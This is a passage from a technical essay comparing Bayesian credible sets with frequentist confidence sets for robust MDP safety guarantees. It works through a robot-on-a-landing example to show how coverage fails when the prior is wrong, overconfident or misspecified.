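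An ellipsoid that holds 1 − ε of the posterior has to be larger than the smallest ambiguity set. With S possible next states, the probabilities have S − 1 free dimensions, and the squared distance from the mean, in standard deviations, has a χ² distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. The credible ellipsoid therefore has radius R = √χ², where χ² is the 1 − ε quantile of that distribution. Any region that fits inside a smaller copy of this ellipsoid holds less than 1 − ε of the posterior, so every credible region, whatever its shape, extends at least √χ²/z times as far as the smallest set in some direction. This factor grows as the square root of the number of dimensions. Gupta proves a similar result for confidence regions.

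| Possible next states | Factor at ε = 0.05 | Factor at ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 6.75 | 3.75 |

The last column uses 0.0005, the level that a union bound over 100 state-action pairs requires when δ is 0.05. Going from 0.05 to this level doubles z, from 1.64 to 3.29, but for 100 next states it raises √χ² only from 11.1 to 12.3. At extremely strict levels, the factor approaches one. The factor grows with the number of next states that an action can lead to, although Lobo and colleagues, who adapt the theorem to MDPs, emphasise the number of states. If each action has only three possible next states, and the planner knows which, credible sets with the best shape are only 18 per cent too wide at the stricter level, however large the MDP is.

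This also helps explain the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example. The credible ball's guarantee was about 5.2 times as far below the mean as the quantile was, whereas Gupta's factor for three outcomes at ε = 0.2 is 2.1. Much of the gap therefore comes from the ball's poor fit to a lopsided posterior, and a better-shaped credible region would close part of it. The weights of Behzadian and colleagues are meant to improve the shape, but their midpoint rule would leave the ball unchanged here because the payoffs take only two values.

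The ellipsoid carries no guarantee for a finite dataset. Gupta therefore constructs other sets that do. One uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a Dirichlet posterior whose parameters sum to τ, the set contains every p with

Σ μᵢ ln(μᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ ln(1/ε)/τ.

In the limit, this set is larger than the smallest one by a factor of at most √(2 ln(1/ε))/z, which is 1.49 at ε = 0.05 for any number of next states. The best credible region has the same factor with three next states, so this set is smaller than that region only when there are more than three. For the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, it guarantees a return of 0.03, which is better than the credible ball but far below the quantile. Its clear advantage over RSVF is that it satisfies the second of the two conditions on w for every value function, so a planner can build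 it once and solve the robust MDP without a loop.

### The role of concavity

Gupta's reduction in the size of the ambiguity set applies to constraints that are concave in the unknown probabilities. These include constraints on expected values, which are linear in the probabilities, and limits on CVaR. The reduction disappears for some convex constraints.

Suppose the true distribution is required to lie within x standard deviations of a reference point close to the posterior mean. A planner with an ambiguity set accepts this claim if the whole set lies within that distance. For the claim to have posterior probability of at least 1 − ε, the ellipsoid of radius x must contain at least 1 − ε of the posterior probability. So if the planner is to accept only claims with that probability, its set must extend at least as far as the 1 − ε credible ellipsoid in some direction. A small set can therefore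 support a claim about a policy's expected value, but a claim that the estimated model is accurate needs a credible region.

Both RSVF and the VaR operator apply the argument to one-step expected values, because these are linear in the transition probabilities and the discounted return is not. They then use a union bound to combine the results across states.

### When small sets also have frequentist coverage

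A small set has no frequentist guarantee in general, but Gupta shows that the decision based on it often has the right error rate in large samples. If the constraints are linear in the unknown parameters, the problem would have a unique best decision if those parameters were known, and some regularity conditions hold, then the share of datasets for which the chosen decision violates a given constraint is at most ε in the limit.

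Uniqueness matters because having a single best option makes the owner's choice stable as the log grows. On a ramp where the robot goes left with probability 0.7, he chooses left for almost every long log, and his bound is too high for about 5 per cent of them. On the balanced ramp, the two sides are equally good, so chance differences in the log determine his choice however long the log is, and his bound remains too high for about 10 per cent of logs. Near-ties cause the same problem until there are enough data to separate the options. They are common in planning; the robot's two routes, for example, had posterior mean returns of 67 and 64.

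### Sets of distributions built around the posterior

Gupta's work belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses a decision against the worst probability distribution in a set, usually without a sequence of states. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, also use the posterior to build ambiguity sets in this field, but they don't use the half-space argument. They propose two sets:

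- The posterior predictive set contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the posterior predictive distribution is at most some tolerance. (The posterior predictive distribution is the average of the possible models, weighted by the posterior.)
- The posterior expectation set contains every distribution whose KL divergence from a model, averaged over the posterior, is at most the tolerance.

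Unlike Gupta's sets, both can include distributions outside the assumed family of models, such as a skewed distribution when the planner has assumed a Gaussian. The worst case is a valid bound if the tolerance is large enough for the set to contain the true distribution. The required tolerance depends on that unknown distribution, so in practice Dellaporta and colleagues estimate it from the data. The resulting bound has no stated posterior probability, unlike those from RSVF or the VaR operator. The main advantage of their sets is computational, because the worst-case problem reduces to one expectation, while an earlier Bayesian method needed two nested ones.

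For a large class of models that includes the Dirichlet case, the posterior expectation set is a KL ball around a single distribution. For next-state probabilities, this centre gives each outcome a probability proportional to the exponential of its average log probability under the posterior, so rare outcomes get less weight than they do in the posterior mean. With the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, the bad outcome has a probability of 0.029 at the centre, compared with 0.048 under the posterior mean. If the rare outcome is an accident, the set is therefore centred on a more optimistic estimate, and the tolerance must be large enough to compensate.

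## How much tighter the Bayesian sets are, and why

In experiments published between 2019 and 2023, Bayesian ambiguity sets gave better guarantees than frequentist ones on nearly every benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin. But almost all the frequentist sets were built with Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events and for large numbers of states. The margins therefore reflect both the benefit of a prior and the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality.

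### A single Bellman update

Petrik and Russell began with a single update. An action leads to one of five states with known values from 1 to 5, the prior is uniform, and the true distribution is drawn from that prior. For each sample size, they generated 200 datasets, computed a 95 per cent lower bound on the expected value for each, and measured how far the bound was from the true value. Credible balls gave smaller errors than Hoeffding balls, and RSVF gave the smallest. The bound never exceeded the true value with either kind of ball, but it did in about 5 per cent of the datasets with RSVF.

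They plot the errors without listing them, but a typical case is easy to calculate. Suppose 50 observations fall evenly on the five states, so the posterior is Dirichlet(11, 11, 11, 11, 11). The expected value then has a posterior mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

| Method | 95 per cent lower bound | Distance below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding ball | 2.04 | 0.96 |
| Credible ball | 2.29 | 0.71 |
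| Posterior quantile, as in RSVF | 2.69 | 0.31 |

The credible ball's bound is 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, so it should fail about once in 10,000 datasets, and a test with 200 datasets would almost certainly show no failures. RSVF's failure rate of 5 per cent is also predictable, because the true distributions were drawn from the prior, and coverage averaged over the prior equals the posterior probability. This rate is a useful check on the calculation, but it gives no evidence of how often RSVF fails when the prior makes the true distribution improbable.

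In a second version of the test, the five states are stock levels. Demand is normal with a known standard deviation of 1, and its unknown mean has a normal prior centred on 3. Credible balls did much better than Hoeffding balls in this version. But besides the prior, the model specifies that mean demand alone determines all five probabilities. A frequentist who knew this could have used an ordinary confidence interval for mean demand, but the Hoeffding ball does not use it.

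### Full planning problems

In RiverSwim with a uniform prior, Petrik and Russell found that credible balls were only slightly better than Hoeffding balls over 100 repetitions, while RSVF was clearly better. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the credible balls because the Hoeffding version treated every transition missing from the data as impossible, while the uniform prior gave some probability to every state. Ruling out unseen transitions makes the Hoeffding ball smaller, but it would be a serious mistake in a safety claim, since it would imply that a robot that had not yet fallen could not fall.

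In the other planning problem, a manager decides when to treat a growing population. The informative prior comes from an exponential growth model. At the 90 per cent level, credible balls were tighter than Hoeffding balls, and RSVF was again tighter than both.

None of the robust methods gave a bound that was too high in either problem. If RSVF's bound were too high for 5 per cent of RiverSwim datasets, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 datasets would be 0.006, so even this bound is looser than it needs to be.

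The test data were also more convenient than a real log. Every state had the same number of samples, and the plots in Russel and Petrik's slides start at 20 samples with a uniform prior and 50 with an informative one, whereas the robot had tried cutting across only ten times.

### The gain from reshaping the sets

In 2021, Behzadian and colleagues compared plain and reshaped balls on five problems, with 20 observations of each state-action pair and δ = 0.05. The problems were RiverSwim, a machine that wears out, a pest population, a shop's inventory, and cart-pole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The table shows the loss, which is how far the guaranteed return falls below the best return under the posterior mean model, divided by the absolute value of that best return. A loss of zero may be unattainable.

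| Set | RiverSwim | Machine | Population | Inventory | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible L1, plain | 0.60 | 1.56 | 5.24 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Credible L∞, plain | 0.60 | 1.56 | 5.50 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Credible L1, reshaped | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Credible L∞, reshaped | 0.31 | 0.39 | 3.10 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Hoeffding L1, plain | 0.80 | 5.83 | 5.66 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Hoeffding L∞, plain | 0.76 | 3.45 | 5.65 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
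| Hoeffding L1, reshaped | 0.53 | 1.05 | 5.55 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Hoeffding L∞, reshaped | 0.43 | 0.94 | 5.56 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Reshaping the L1 balls reduced the loss by a factor of 2.8 for credible sets and 1.6 for Hoeffding sets, as geometric means over the five problems. The raw returns in the paper's appendix imply a smaller gain for the credible sets, about 2.3, mainly because they give a reshaped cart-pole loss of 0.26 instead of 0.12. In these tests, reshaping a credible ball helped more than replacing a plain Hoeffding L1 ball with a plain credible one, which reduced the loss by a factor of only 1.4, also as a geometric mean.

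On the larger problems, the Hoeffding ball hardly restricted the adversary. With 20 observations, two actions and 50 possible next states, the formula gives a radius of 2.06. No two distributions are more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so a ball of that radius contains every distribution. Relaxing δ from 0.05 to 0.5 changed the reported guarantee for the population problem only from −27,501 to −27,499, which is consistent with a ball that large.

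Behzadian and colleagues also tried Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance and is usually tighter for rare events, but saw little difference. Their version loses this advantage because it assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4, for every probability. For a plain ball of radius ψ, the exponent in their failure probability is −3ψ²n/(6 + 4ψ), compared with −3ψ²n/6 for Hoeffding, so their Bernstein bound is always weaker. The experiment doesn't show how well a bound that used the actual variance would do.

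The Bayesian results also need some caution. With only 20 posterior draws per pair, the radius in RiverSwim should be the same whether δ is 0.5 or 0.05. Yet the reported guarantee for the plain L1 ball is 33,887 at δ = 0.5 and 25,252 at δ = 0.05. Either chance differences between draws changed the guarantee by about a quarter, or the experiment included a step that the paper doesn't describe.

### The policies that result

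In 2023, Lobo and colleagues tested whether less pessimistic sets lead to better policies. They drew two collections of models from the posterior, trained each method on random subsets of one collection, and reported the 5 per cent quantile of the resulting policy's return over the other collection. The two population columns differ in the number of posterior samples. Each entry gives a mean and the half-width of its 95 per cent interval.

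| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator | 68.5 ± 5.1 | 458.0 ± 0.7 | −3,102 ± 430 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| VaR operator, normal approximation | 67.3 ± 0 | 452.8 ± 0.0 | −4,006 ± 9 | −4,570 ± 39 |
| Credible L1, plain | 67.3 ± 0 | 369.7 ± 0 | −5,615 ± 80 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
| Credible L1, reshaped | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 454.1 ± 4.2 | −5,290 ± 1,084 | −5,408 ± 225 |
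| Soft-robust | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 460.6 ± 0 | −3,647 ± 95 | −6,933 ± 154 |
| Hoeffding, plain | 51.5 ± 6.1 | 0 ± 0 | −8,648 ± 60 | −9,127 ± 141 |

The VaR operator clearly beats the credible balls on the population problems. In RiverSwim, the operator and the credible balls perform almost equally, and in the inventory problem the reshaped ball comes within 1 per cent of the operator. The soft-robust method is slightly ahead in the inventory problem even though it has no percentile guarantee, and at δ = 0.3 it also does better on RiverSwim and the population problem. Credible L∞ balls are sometimes much worse, returning only 199 in the inventory problem.

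The test models come from the same posterior as the training models, so these figures measure how closely each method approximates the percentile criterion. They would look much the same even if the prior were badly wrong. The problems are also small; the largest in the three studies is cart-pole, whose continuous states Behzadian and colleagues grouped into 200 cells.

### One hazard never seen in 100 trials

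An example with a single unknown probability helps separate the effect of the prior from the effect of a loose inequality. Suppose a robot has crossed a landing 100 times without falling, and its owner wants a 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a fall per crossing. The last column gives the probability of 100 safe crossings if the true chance of a fall equalled the bound.

| Method | Upper bound | Chance of no falls in 100 |
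|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.122 | 0.000002 |
| Bernstein, with variance p(1 − p) | 0.075 | 0.0004 |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) | 0.0295 | 0.050 |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 0.0292 | 0.052 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½) | 0.019 | 0.15 |
| Informative prior, Beta(1, 999) | 0.0027 | 0.76 |

Hoeffding's bound, √(ln 20/200) ≈ 0.122, holds for any independent measurements between 0 and 1, whose variance can be as high as 1/4. A hazard with a probability of 3 per cent has a variance of only 0.03, so the bound is far looser than 95 per cent confidence requires. If the chance of a fall were 12.2 per cent, the probability of 100 safe crossings would be two in a million.

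With no falls, the upper limit of the exact interval solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 101), and the upper limit solves (1 − p)¹⁰¹ = 0.05. The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as one extra safe crossing. If a frequentist replaces the Hoeffding bound with the exact interval, nearly all of the difference from the uniform-prior bound disappears.

The choice of bound has an even larger effect on how much data the owner needs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a fall is at most 1 per cent, he needs 14,979 crossings without a fall using Hoeffding, 299 using Clopper–Pearson and 298 using the uniform prior. With no falls in n crossings, the Hoeffding bound shrinks as 1/√n and the Clopper–Pearson bound as roughly 3/n.

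The bound is lower with the Jeffreys prior because that prior puts extra weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. This reduces coverage for some true values. If the chance of a fall is just above 0.019, the robot completes 100 safe crossings with probability 0.15. The bound is then too low, so its coverage at that value is 85 per cent.

The Beta(1, 999) prior gives a 95 per cent bound of 0.0030 before the robot has made any crossings, and the 100 safe crossings only lower it to 0.0027. Almost all of the improvement over the exact interval comes from the prior, so how far the bound can be trusted depends on the evidence for that prior.

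Exact intervals help less with common events. If an event happens in 50 of 100 trials, the upper bounds are 0.622 with Hoeffding, 0.586 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.581 with the uniform prior. The Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, although their worst-case widths shrink at the same rate. The improvement is large for probabilities near 0 or 1, and the probability of an accident should be near 0.

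### Exact intervals in a robust MDP

The same comparison works for the robot that always cuts across, using its ten recorded attempts. Each method below builds a separate interval for each of the three outcomes and divides δ = 0.1 equally among them.

| Intervals | Highest chance of falling | Lowest chance of docking | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.65 | 0.05 | 6.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.58 | 0.17 | 21.9 |
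| Credible, uniform prior | 0.51 | 0.19 | 26.5 |

About three quarters of the increase from 6.5 to 26.5 comes from using the exact interval. The rest comes from the prior. Its three pseudo-counts matter when there are only ten observations, but would make very little difference with 260, as for the wall route.

Exact intervals have become common in statistical model checking, which uses sampled runs to check whether a system meets a requirement. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared Hoeffding, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses Clopper–Pearson to get tighter intervals for transition probabilities, and credits their work for this. In 2026, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* described Clopper–Pearson as a standard choice for interval MDPs.

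Wilson intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, are often narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals, but their coverage can fall below the stated level. For 100 safe crossings, the Wilson upper bound is 0.026, and its coverage is only 93 per cent if the true chance of a fall is just above that. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for this reason. Its shield determines which actions are safe when sensors may misread the state, and its guarantee requires intervals that contain the true error rates with a stated probability. Because these intervals are wider, the shield permits fewer actions.

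*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) shows how much data exact intervals need in a full MDP. It computes a lower bound on the return a policy would have earned on runs that an agent has already completed. In a grid world, the average lower bound was 249 when the transition probabilities were known. With Clopper–Pearson intervals at an overall confidence level of 90 per cent, it was 183 after 10,000 simulated paths, 228 after 100,000 and 241 after a million. Each tenfold increase in data reduced the gap to 249 by a factor of about three, close to the √10 expected from ordinary sampling error.

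Lally and colleagues note that more sample-efficient methods might tighten the bounds further, but they do not test credible sets. The studies from 2019 to 2023 include credible sets but not Clopper–Pearson intervals, so none of this work compares the two. Judging from the robot's figures, a uniform prior would probably improve little on exact intervals once each action has a few hundred observations. Reshaping and the half-space argument improve the sets separately. A frequentist can also reshape a set, but would lose the guarantee by using the half-space argument.

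### Known structure without a prior distribution

An informative Bayesian model contributes, in part, the knowledge that several probabilities have a common cause, and frequentist sets can use this knowledge too. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication at each position is a known weighted average of the two unknown reliabilities. An interval for the chance at one position therefore restricts the reliabilities, and combining the restrictions from all positions can tighten every interval, including those for positions with no data.

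The method was tested on models with up to 1.7 million states, a much larger scale than in the tests of the Bayesian sets. With 100,000 sampled runs and 99.9 per cent confidence, it gave substantially tighter results than separate intervals, even though those intervals already pooled data for transitions with identical formulas.

Pooling alone can tighten the bounds considerably. Suppose a building has 25 landings with the same surface, and the robot has crossed each of them 100 times without falling. If the owner treats the landings separately and wants all 25 bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, the exact upper bound on the chance of a fall is 0.060 for each landing. If he knows that this chance is the same on all of them, he can pool the 2,500 crossings and get a bound of 0.0012. This is lower than the bound from the Beta(1, 999) prior on one landing, and it needs no prior.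 But if one landing is more slippery than the rest, the pooled bound may be too low for it.

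## What the guarantee means when the prior is wrong or overconfident

With a Beta(1, 999) prior, 100 crossings without a fall give a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.0027 on the fall rate, about a tenth of the exact binomial bound. Suppose the robot actually falls on one crossing in a hundred. The prior gives a probability of only 0.00004 to a fall rate at least that high. Given this prior and this log, it is still valid to deduce that the fall rate is below 0.0027 with probability 0.95, but such bounds are no longer correct 95 per cent of the time.

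### A 95 per cent bound that almost always fails

After k falls in n crossings, the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 999 + n − k). The nominal 95 per cent bound covers the true hazard of 0.01 if at least 5 per cent of the posterior lies above 0.01. That share equals the probability of at most k successes in 999 + n independent trials with success probability 0.01. For n = 100, it is 0.037 with five falls and 0.078 with six, so the bound covers the true hazard only if there are at least six falls. The expected number is one, and six or more occur in about one dataset in 1,900. The exact binomial bound covers the true hazard in every dataset, since it is 0.0295 even with no falls.

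The 999 extra trials in this calculation have a simple meaning. The credible bound is the same as the exact binomial bound for a log with 999 imaginary safe crossings added, and real crossings dilute the imaginary ones slowly:

| Crossings | Expected falls | Falls needed for the bound to reach 0.01 | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 | 21 |
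| 2,000 | 20 | 21 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 48 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 93 | 77 |

Coverage rises overall but drops repeatedly along the way, because falls come in whole numbers. It first passes 50 per cent at about 2,400 crossings, stays above that level from about 3,000, and reaches 90 per cent at about 70,000. Short logs also give the owner little warning, because 37 per cent of logs with 100 crossings contain no falls, as the owner would expect under the prior.

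In *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023) show the same failure in a bandit whose mean reward is a linear function of 20 known features. They drew the true coefficients θ* at random, generated noisy rewards and computed intervals for the reward function under three Gaussian priors: a broad one centred on zero, a narrow one centred on θ*, and an equally narrow one centred on −θ*. They compared credible intervals with martingale confidence bounds, in which the prior affects only the width. Both were meant to hold in all rounds at once.

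With the first two priors, the credible intervals were slightly tighter. With the third, the martingale bounds widened, while the credible interval, as Flynn and colleagues put it, "becomes wrong". This is an extreme test on one plotted function. The truth typically lies about 28 prior standard deviations from the centre of the wrong prior, and the second prior is centred exactly on the truth, which no engineer could achieve. The experiment shows how each method can fail when the prior is bad, but not how often real priors are that bad.

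### What the 95 per cent could refer to

On a subjective reading, 0.95 is the degree of belief of a person who holds the prior. This reading makes sense for a system that will be built only once, and it lets engineers use knowledge that is not in the log, such as tests of the floor material. A person who accepts the prior must, by the laws of probability, also accept the conclusion.

Only people who share the prior have reason to accept the guarantee as a safety claim, though. After 100 safe crossings, an owner with a Beta(1, 999) prior reports a bound of 0.0027 and an inspector with a uniform prior reports 0.029. Neither has made a mistake, and there isn't enough data in the log to determine which of them is right. The owner also benefits from a low bound, and the people who walk under the landing did not choose his prior. The betting test of de Heide and Grünwald can show that he doesn't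 believe his own prior, but passing the test shows only that he is sincere.

The claim can also describe a long-run rate over a population of systems. If hazards vary between landings according to the prior, 95 per cent of the bounds are correct, by the coverage identity. This rate is a physical frequency that a company with records from a thousand landings can check. Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, defend this kind of average guarantee as the natural objective when a practitioner knows which tasks are plausible. Their learning agent trains on simulated tasks drawn from the prior, so during training the population exists by construction.

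A real landing could be counted among all indoor landings, all polished stone landings or all landings in buildings with a leaking roof. Each population has a different distribution of hazards, and the landing itself doesn't determine which one to use. For a new type of system, there may be no earlier population. Even with the right population, the guarantee holds only on average, so the bound can fail on all the most dangerous landings if they are rare enough.

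The most demanding reading is calibrated coverage, the frequentist guarantee, which gives the owner of an unusually slippery landing the same protection as everybody else. A regulator can accept such a claim without agreeing on a prior. But *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that credible intervals typically have coverage guarantees only in the limit of large samples. Anyone who claims coverage for a credible set therefore has to prove it or simulate it at each plausible true model, and a large MDP has a great many of these.

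It also requires more data or reduces precision. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) found in experiments that confidence sequences took slightly longer to stop than Bayesian methods. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (2024) used Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are wider than Beta intervals, because its samples came from a simulation and were easy to generate. Robot falls are expensive, so the owner has more reason to want a prior.

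Of the three readings, only the subjective one holds unchanged when the prior is wrong, but it is also the least informative about accidents. How far the population reading holds depends on how wrong the prior is.

### When the prior describes a different population

Let e(P) be the share of datasets for which the bound is wrong when P is the true model. If the bound fails with posterior probability at most δ for every dataset, the average of e(P) over the prior density f is at most δ. Now suppose the systems in use have a different density f*, which is nowhere more than C times as high as f. Then

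∫ e(P) f*(P) dP ≤ C ∫ e(P) f(P) dP ≤ Cδ.

Other measures of the distance between f* and f give similar limits. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Since e(P) lies between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is at most δ + TV. The χ² divergence is the average over the prior of (f*/f − 1)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average failure rate is at most δ + √(χ² δ(1 − δ)).

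Suppose the prior says that 1 per cent of landings are wet when the true share is 5 per cent, but otherwise describes wet and dry landings correctly. Then C is 5, TV is 0.04 and χ² is 0.16. In the worst case, the bound's failures are concentrated on wet landings.

| Limit on the average failure rate | δ = 0.05 (%) | δ = 0.001 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 25 | 0.5 |
| χ² divergence | 13.8 | 1.4 |
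| Total variation | 9 | 4.1 |
| Exact worst case | 8.8 | 0.5 |

The density ratio gives the better limit when δ is small, because that limit scales with δ. An owner who can justify C = 5 and needs a failure rate of at most 5 per cent can compute the bound at δ = 0.01.

A value of C is hard to defend because the bound on the ratio has to hold in the tail, where there are hardly any data. If the prior is Beta(1, 999) and the hazards actually follow Beta(1, 499), the average landing is only twice as dangerous as the owner thinks. But f*/f is about 0.5(1 − p)^(−500), which grows without limit as p approaches 1, so no finite C exists. Total variation still works here because it is only 0.25, which limits the failure rate to 30 per cent. The actual rate before any crossings is 22 per cent. If every landing has the same hazard of 0.01, however, the population is a single point, C is infinite and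 total variation is 1. None of the three limits then rules out a failure rate of 100 per cent, which is consistent with the 0.05 per cent coverage in the first table.

Returns are more sensitive to an error in the prior than failure rates are. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on one random draw from the posterior. Over H rounds, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most 2H² · TV · B, where B is an upper bound on the difference between the actions' mean rewards. With TV = 0.04, this limit exceeds the largest possible loss, HB, from 13 rounds onward. So even if an error in the prior has little effect on one decision, it may be impossible to bound its effect usefully over a long run.

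### Kinds of error

More data can correct for a prior with too many pseudo-counts, but the number of trials needed grows roughly with the square of the pseudo-counts. If the true hazard is 0.01, the 999 imaginary crossings lack about ten falls that real crossings would have produced. Chance variation in the number of real falls grows only as √n, so it takes thousands of crossings before a shortfall of ten is within normal chance variation. A Beta(10, 9990) prior has the same mean but ten times the pseudo-counts, and it takes about 300,000 crossings before the bound covers the true hazard in half of the datasets.

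If the prior gives a dangerous transition probability zero, no amount of data can correct it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the product stays zero. Until the robot falls, the posterior contains only models in which it never falls, so the bound is zero for every δ. Once it falls, the logged data have probability zero under every model in the prior, and the posterior is undefined. Planners introduce this kind of prior by accident when they list only the transitions that occur in the log, or when the state space leaves out a possible state, such as the robot being wedged in a lift door.

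A tiny pseudo-count avoids the zero but doesn't give a meaningful bound. If falling has a pseudo-count of 0.001 and the other outcomes together have 2, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a fall is below 10⁻²² before the first crossing. One fall raises the parameter to 1.001 and largely corrects the error, but this is too late for a safety claim, which also has to cover the first fall.

The "uninformative" flat Dirichlet prior, with a pseudo-count of 1 for each next state, can be overconfident when there are many next states. With K next states, it gives the probability of each one a Beta(1, K − 1) prior. If K = 1,000 and one of the states is the bottom of the stairs, the probability of landing there has a Beta(1, 999) prior, which is the overconfident prior in the example above. If 500 of the 1,000 states are unsafe instead, the probability of moving to an unsafe state has a Beta(500,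 500) prior, which puts about 94% of its mass between 0.47 and 0.53. A planner with this prior is extremely confident that the action is dangerous. Splitting one state into several also changes the prior, even though it changes nothing in the world.

The flat prior also constrains the expected value of the next state, giving it a standard deviation equal to the spread of the state values divided by √(K + 1), or about 3 per cent of that spread for K = 1,000. The planner would claim to know the action's value quite precisely before anyone has tried it. Some version of this problem is unavoidable, and *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) links it to a proof that no truly non-informative prior exists.

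Wrongly assuming that state-action pairs are independent harms some methods more than others. In the earlier example of the route across 25 landings, the 5 per cent quantile of the total return is 95.9 if the landings' contributions are independent. If one cause, such as the humidity in the building, moves them all together, the standard deviation of the total is 12.5 instead of 2.5. The true return is then below 95.9 with probability 0.37, so the bound from the percentile criterion fails about seven times as often as it should. Adding the 25 separate quantiles gives 79.4, which is needlessly pessimistic if the contributions are independent but is the exact 5 per cent quantile if they all move together.

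Rectangular credible sets are more robust to this error because a union bound holds however the pairs depend on each other. If each pair's prior is right on its own, the sets contain the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over systems and datasets. For a particular log, the probability of failure may still exceed δ. For example, if the robot has just slipped on 24 landings, an independent posterior for the twenty-fifth does not reflect those slips.

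The last kind of error comes from the assumption, separate from the prior, that one fixed MDP produced the data. Suppose the landing is wet on one day in ten, a crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.5 on wet days and 0.01 on dry ones, and the state doesn't include wetness. The long-run hazard is 0.059. A robot makes 100 crossings a day for ten days. With probability 0.35, all ten days are dry. The log then contains about ten falls in 1,000 crossings, and the 95 per cent bound under a uniform prior is near 0.017. The bound therefore fails in about 35 per cent of logs, because the owner has counted the 1,000 crossings as independent observations although they sample only ten days of weather.

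The exact binomial bound fails just as often, since it makes the same assumption. More crossings per day would make both bounds tighter but not more reliable. If the floor slowly wears smooth, even a log covering many days records the landing as it used to be, and the posterior keeps narrowing around out-of-date values.

### The reply from large samples

The usual answer to worries about priors is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. By this theorem, the posterior for a large sample is close to a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the same covariance as that estimate has over repeated datasets. A 95 per cent credible interval then has coverage close to 95 per cent for any fixed true model, and different priors give nearly the same interval. Gupta reports a similar result for investment portfolios, where solutions based on his Bayesian sets often had good frequentist behaviour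 in tests on real and simulated data, even with moderate amounts of data.

The theorem has conditions, and each of them can fail in a safety problem:

- The true model is one of those the prior allows, with positive and continuous prior density around it.
- No transition probability that matters is exactly 0 or 1.
- The number of unknown parameters is fixed and finite.
- The data contain ever more information about every parameter. For MDPs, Lobo and colleagues assume that the log contains every state-action pair infinitely often in the limit and that the influence of the prior vanishes.

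The third condition matters for robots with continuous states because engineers often model their dynamics with Gaussian processes, which are priors over whole functions. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) reports that credible intervals from such models appear to be inconsistent under even minor errors in the prior, and attributes this to the models' infinite dimension.

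For rare hazards, the number of crossings is a poor measure of the sample size. The Gaussian approximation needs a reasonable number of falls, and a hazard of one in 10,000 takes about 100,000 crossings to produce ten. Until the first fall, the likelihood is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is highest at p = 0 and far from Gaussian. After n safe crossings, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3.0/n with a uniform prior and 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior. Both bounds shrink as n grows, but their ratio stays the same, so the prior's relative effect doesn't fade while the robot hasn't fallen. An owner who needs to show that a hazard is below some limit would thus need over 50 per cent more safe crossings with the uniform prior than with the Jeffreys prior, however strict the limit.

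Rarely visited states are a problem because the agent's own choices determine what data it collects. If a careful robot stops cutting across after falling twice in ten attempts, its posterior for that action stays the same even after a million trips along the wall. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) proves a polynomial bound on the exploration its agent needs, but the bound depends on how densely the prior covers models near the true one.

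*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example in which a wrong prior keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. Safe actions succeed half the time. There is a real chance that any given risky action succeeds three quarters of the time, but the agent's prior puts that chance at 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. Under Thompson sampling, the agent tries a risky action only when a posterior draw makes it look better than a safe one. With a fixed number of actions, this almost never happens in T rounds, so the average loss per round stays above a positive constant however large T is. The prior in this example was too pessimistic, and the only harm was a lower return. But an agent can also wrongly believe that an emergency procedure is safe, and it won't collect the data to correct that belief if it never has occasion to use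 the procedure.
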